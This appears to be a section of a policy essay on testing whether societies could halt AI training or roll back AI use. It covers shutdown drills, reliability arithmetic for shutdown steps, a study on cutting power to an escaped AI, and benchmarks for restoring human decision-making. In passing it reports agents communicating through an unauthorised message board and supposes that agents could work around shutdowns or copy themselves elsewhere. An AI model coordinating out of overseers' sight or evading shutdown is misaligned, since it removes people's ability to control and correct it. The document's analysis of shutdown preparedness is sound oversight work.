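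An invented example shows how much visible support for a halt can depend on one person's willingness to speak. Ten legislators privately want to halt AI training. One will say so unprompted, another will speak once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on, so all ten are soon calling for a halt. If the second legislator waits for two colleagues instead of one, the first speaks and nobody follows. All ten still want a halt, but an observer would think that only one does.

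The Iranian revolution also came as a surprise. In September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who went on to lead the revolution, told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. Kuran argues that such revolutions look inevitable afterwards because people then reveal the grievances they had been hiding.

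His measure of "revolutionary potential" is the size of the shift in public support that could occur minus the jump in expected support needed to start it, each as a share of the largest possible shift. In two of his examples, the opposition has no open support at first and the country looks completely calm. In the first, everyone would join if they believed that just over 20% supported the opposition, so the potential is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In the second, expected support would have to exceed 50%, and open support would then reach 80%, so the potential is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

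A lack of open demand for a halt is therefore only weak evidence that people couldn't come to demand one. It also isn't evidence that they secretly want one, because the same reasoning would let anyone claim a hidden majority for any position.

Preference falsification is also more plausible for some groups than others. Americans have little reason to lie to a pollster about AI, and about half already choose a pause when the alternative is to continue. Executives, employees and politicians who depend on AI money have more to lose by speaking openly. In September 2026, after Amodei called for a slower pace, other industry leaders were in rare agreement with him, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed the idea. Those who agreed may have privately wanted a slower pace and been waiting for somebody else to say so, or they may have been reacting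 to public alarm. Kuran defines a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot, so an anonymous vote among executives on a specific halt would be better evidence than their public statements.

### Drills, exercises, simulations and forecasts

Organisations can use tests to learn something about a halt before a real one happens. The available tests differ mainly in how much of the real situation they include.

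| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Switch-off drill | Whether particular people can stop a system and cope for a short time | Whether they could cope for a year, or against determined opposition |
| Staged withdrawal | How work, skills and costs change as people give up AI | What happens if everyone gives it up at once |
| Tabletop exercise | Gaps in plans, and confusion about who is in charge | Whether people and machines would do what the participants assume |
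| Simulation | What follows from stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true |
| Expert forecast | What informed people expect | Much about events with no close precedent |

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a drill in which an organisation tells an AI agent to stand down, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. The organisation should run the drill with agents working as a team. Before the July attack on Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. Testing those agents one at a time could have missed this communication.

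A drill also has to cover more than the agent itself, because payments the agent has already ordered, for instance, may still go through. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that in September, California's governor asked a panel of experts for recommendations that include emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that the shutoffs work. He had vetoed a bill requiring kill switches two years earlier.

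An accident or an order sometimes provides an unplanned test. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, British users lost access without warning, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* complains. Unplanned stops can reveal weaknesses that a drill would miss, because few managers would schedule one so abrupt. But the June restriction affected models so new that hardly anyone depended on them.

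The Norwegian colonoscopy trial is a good model for a staged withdrawal of AI because it includes results from before the doctors had AI, which let researchers tell whether doctors had lost a skill or never had it. A ministry could run a similar trial in one office at a time, but it would not learn what happens when every office is competing for the same few retired caseworkers.

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held a tabletop exercise on AI, in which more than 50 experts from government and industry talked through their response to a security incident without operating real systems. The agency followed it with a playbook for sharing information. The exercise did not cover ordering an industry to stop.

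Rehearsing an unlikely event can be worthwhile. Before the year 2000, New York City tested how its agencies would respond to widespread computer failures. Lebow reports that officials were confident the failures wouldn't happen but used the tests to gather data.

Simulations can cover whole societies and many years, which drills can't. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses evolutionary game theory to look for strategies that could remain stable once many people interact with AI. It assumes that starting conditions don't predict outcomes. If that is right, nobody could use even an accurate description of a society today to predict whether it will end up locked in.

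Expert forecasts have a poor record on sudden political change, as the CIA's study of Iran shows. They also depend on how the question is worded. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when every more violent outcome became impossible. Logically, these are the same question, but the experts thought other outcomes had remained more open when they answered the second version. Surveys of experts about AI should ask both when a halt will become impossible and how long one will remain possible, then check whether the dates match.

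### What a clean record proves

Suppose a hospital has switched off its AI in 30 comparable drills and coped every time. If each drill independently had a probability *p* of failing, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰.

If a hospital completes 30 drills without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10% at 95% confidence, because a rate of 9.5% would produce such a record about 5% of the time. Getting that upper limit below 1% would take about 300 drills without a failure. Even then, the limit would apply only to the conditions drilled. If the hospital always drilled on a quiet Sunday morning in June, the record would be very weak evidence about a Monday in flu season.

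A halt across a country is too large to drill, but people can estimate its chances from its steps: a lawful order, companies that obey it, finding the machines, switching them off, and checking that they stay off. If each of these five steps works 90% of the time and they are independent, all five work

0.9⁵ = 59%

of the time. Lebow uses the same arithmetic to mock long chains of "what ifs". He argues, as a joke, that there would have been no world war or Holocaust if Mozart had lived to 65. It takes at least five steps to get from one to the other, and if each had a 50% chance, the whole chain would have a 3% chance.

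Shared causes of failure change the result. Suppose an emergency has an 8% chance of disabling communications, which makes every step fail. To keep each step's overall success rate at 90%, each must succeed about 97.8% of the time when communications are up. All five steps then succeed together 82% of the time, because failures tend to happen in the same attempt rather than in separate ones.

Shared causes of failure are much worse for backups. If any one of three shutdown methods would be enough, and each independently fails 10% of the time, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. With the same 8% chance of a communications loss that disables all three, they fail together about 8% of the time, or 80 times as often. Backups that look independent may also share a supplier. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper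 Security, expects smaller companies to depend on the same frontier models. If one of those models were shut off, many of these companies could lose both their main tool and their backup.

The 59% figure also covers only one attempt. If the public could try again and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in two would be about 83%. Allowing for a second attempt is reasonable when a halt needs a new law, since campaigners can try again the next year, but not when the aim is to stop an AI system that will have copied itself elsewhere within hours.

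In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examine one route, which is for American officials to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do so swiftly within the law. They identify five ways the attempt could fail. For example, officials might not be able to find the hardware, and their legal authority would be uncertain. They also cite two recent events in which data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. If companies wouldn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

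This is strong evidence against relying on a quick power cut in an emergency. It is much less informative about a halt that takes two years to arrange, which would leave time for court cases and for inspectors to deal with the backup generators. Colgan and colleagues also find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI system rather than how to stop it.

### The drill nobody tries to sabotage

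Nobody has much reason to resist a drill, so a hospital could pass every one and still fail to carry out a real rollback. During a drill, the staff know that the AI will be back on Friday, the supplier keeps its customer, and no company lawyer asks a judge to stop the exercise. In a real rollback, staff, suppliers and company lawyers would all push back, and AI agents might also work around the shutdown.

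This is a good reason to treat a pass as weak evidence, but a failure is still informative. If the hospital can't manage one day without AI when everyone is trying to help, it probably can't manage a month when some of them are trying to stop it.

A failed drill can be stronger evidence than a passed one. Suppose, for illustration, that hospitals able to manage a real rollback pass 95% of drills, and that those unable to manage one still pass 60% because the drill is easy. An able hospital is then only about 1.6 times as likely to pass as an unable one (95/60), but an unable hospital is 8 times as likely to fail as an able one (40/5).

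A failed drill doesn't prove that a real halt would fail, though. The cause might be a missing password, which someone could fix within hours. People may also put up with more in a real emergency than in a rehearsal, as Japanese electricity users did in 2011. The best response to a failed drill is to find the cause, fix it and repeat the drill.

Organisers can also add opposition by asking one team to argue in court against the order, another to keep the AI running by any means the rules allow, and a third to contact the media with stories of patients who might suffer. This wouldn't fully reproduce the opposition of a company with billions of dollars at stake, but it would reveal the easiest ways to defeat a stop, which a real opponent would probably try first.

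### Benchmarking the way back

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations benchmark their ability to restore human decision-making. They point out that current evaluations of AI cover capabilities, safety and alignment, but not its structural effects on who makes decisions. To be able to return to human decision-making, an organisation would need to maintain human expertise, institutional knowledge, and what they call deliberative infrastructure, such as the meetings and procedures through which people reach decisions together.

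In the invented benefits office, a day without AI would test the staff's expertise. To test institutional knowledge, the office might ask staff to explain why the rules are as they are without consulting the system. To test deliberative infrastructure, it could give a panel of managers a difficult policy choice and see whether they can still settle it themselves. It would need to repeat these tests every year, because earlier scores may be out of date after a round of redundancies.

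Boudreaux told RAND that trends matter most. He would track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad an AI system's authority is. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. A fall in override rates could mean that people had stopped paying attention or that the AI had improved, and planted test cases would help to tell which.

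Good scores at every office wouldn't show that the whole country could go back to working without AI, because the offices might be relying on the same people, suppliers and equipment. A hundred firms couldn't all hire the same ten bookkeepers, for example. A national benchmark would need to count these shared resources only once.

### A scale of credibility

Claims about a halt or rollback can be sorted by the kind of support they have.

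| Level | Basis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | It has happened | The US government can get a company to withdraw a newly released model |
| Interpolated | It lies between cases that have happened | A similar order could keep another new model off the market for ten days |
| Supported step by step | Nobody has seen the whole, but there is evidence for each part | If the American and Chinese governments both ordered it, they could shut their largest known training sites for a year |
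| Model-dependent | The answer changes with assumptions that the data can't settle | A country where AI does nearly all essential work could complete a rollback |
| Speculative | Hardly any evidence bears on it | People born in 2080 could never come to want a halt |

A claim is only as well supported as its weakest necessary part. "The world could halt frontier training for twenty years" requires shutting down large data centres, and there is evidence for each step of that. It also requires that secret research not catch up, which depends on how fast training methods improve, so the whole claim is model-dependent.

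The same scale applies to the claim that a halt is impossible. That claim covers every wish a society could form and every way it could act on it, so it usually can't rank higher than model-dependent. Narrower versions can rank higher. For example, there is good step-by-step support for the claim that no government could delete every private copy of an open-weight model.

The evidence is weaker still for claims that a loss of influence is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses *H*, from 0 to 1, for how much effective influence people have at a given time, and *Q* for the probability that they avoid losing it permanently. A society could have a low *H* and a high *Q* if people had little influence now but would probably regain it. Drills and benchmarks provide evidence about *H*, but *Q* depends on the whole future, including institutions and technologies nobody has thought of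 yet.

Better tests can move a claim up the scale. If the society that had three stops withdrew AI from a fifth of its uses for a year, the three formulas would predict losses of about 19, 73 and 126 days of output. Those predictions are far enough apart for ordinary records to show which formula came closest. A year without any AI would still lie outside the data, but planners would have a much better reason to choose one estimate over the others.
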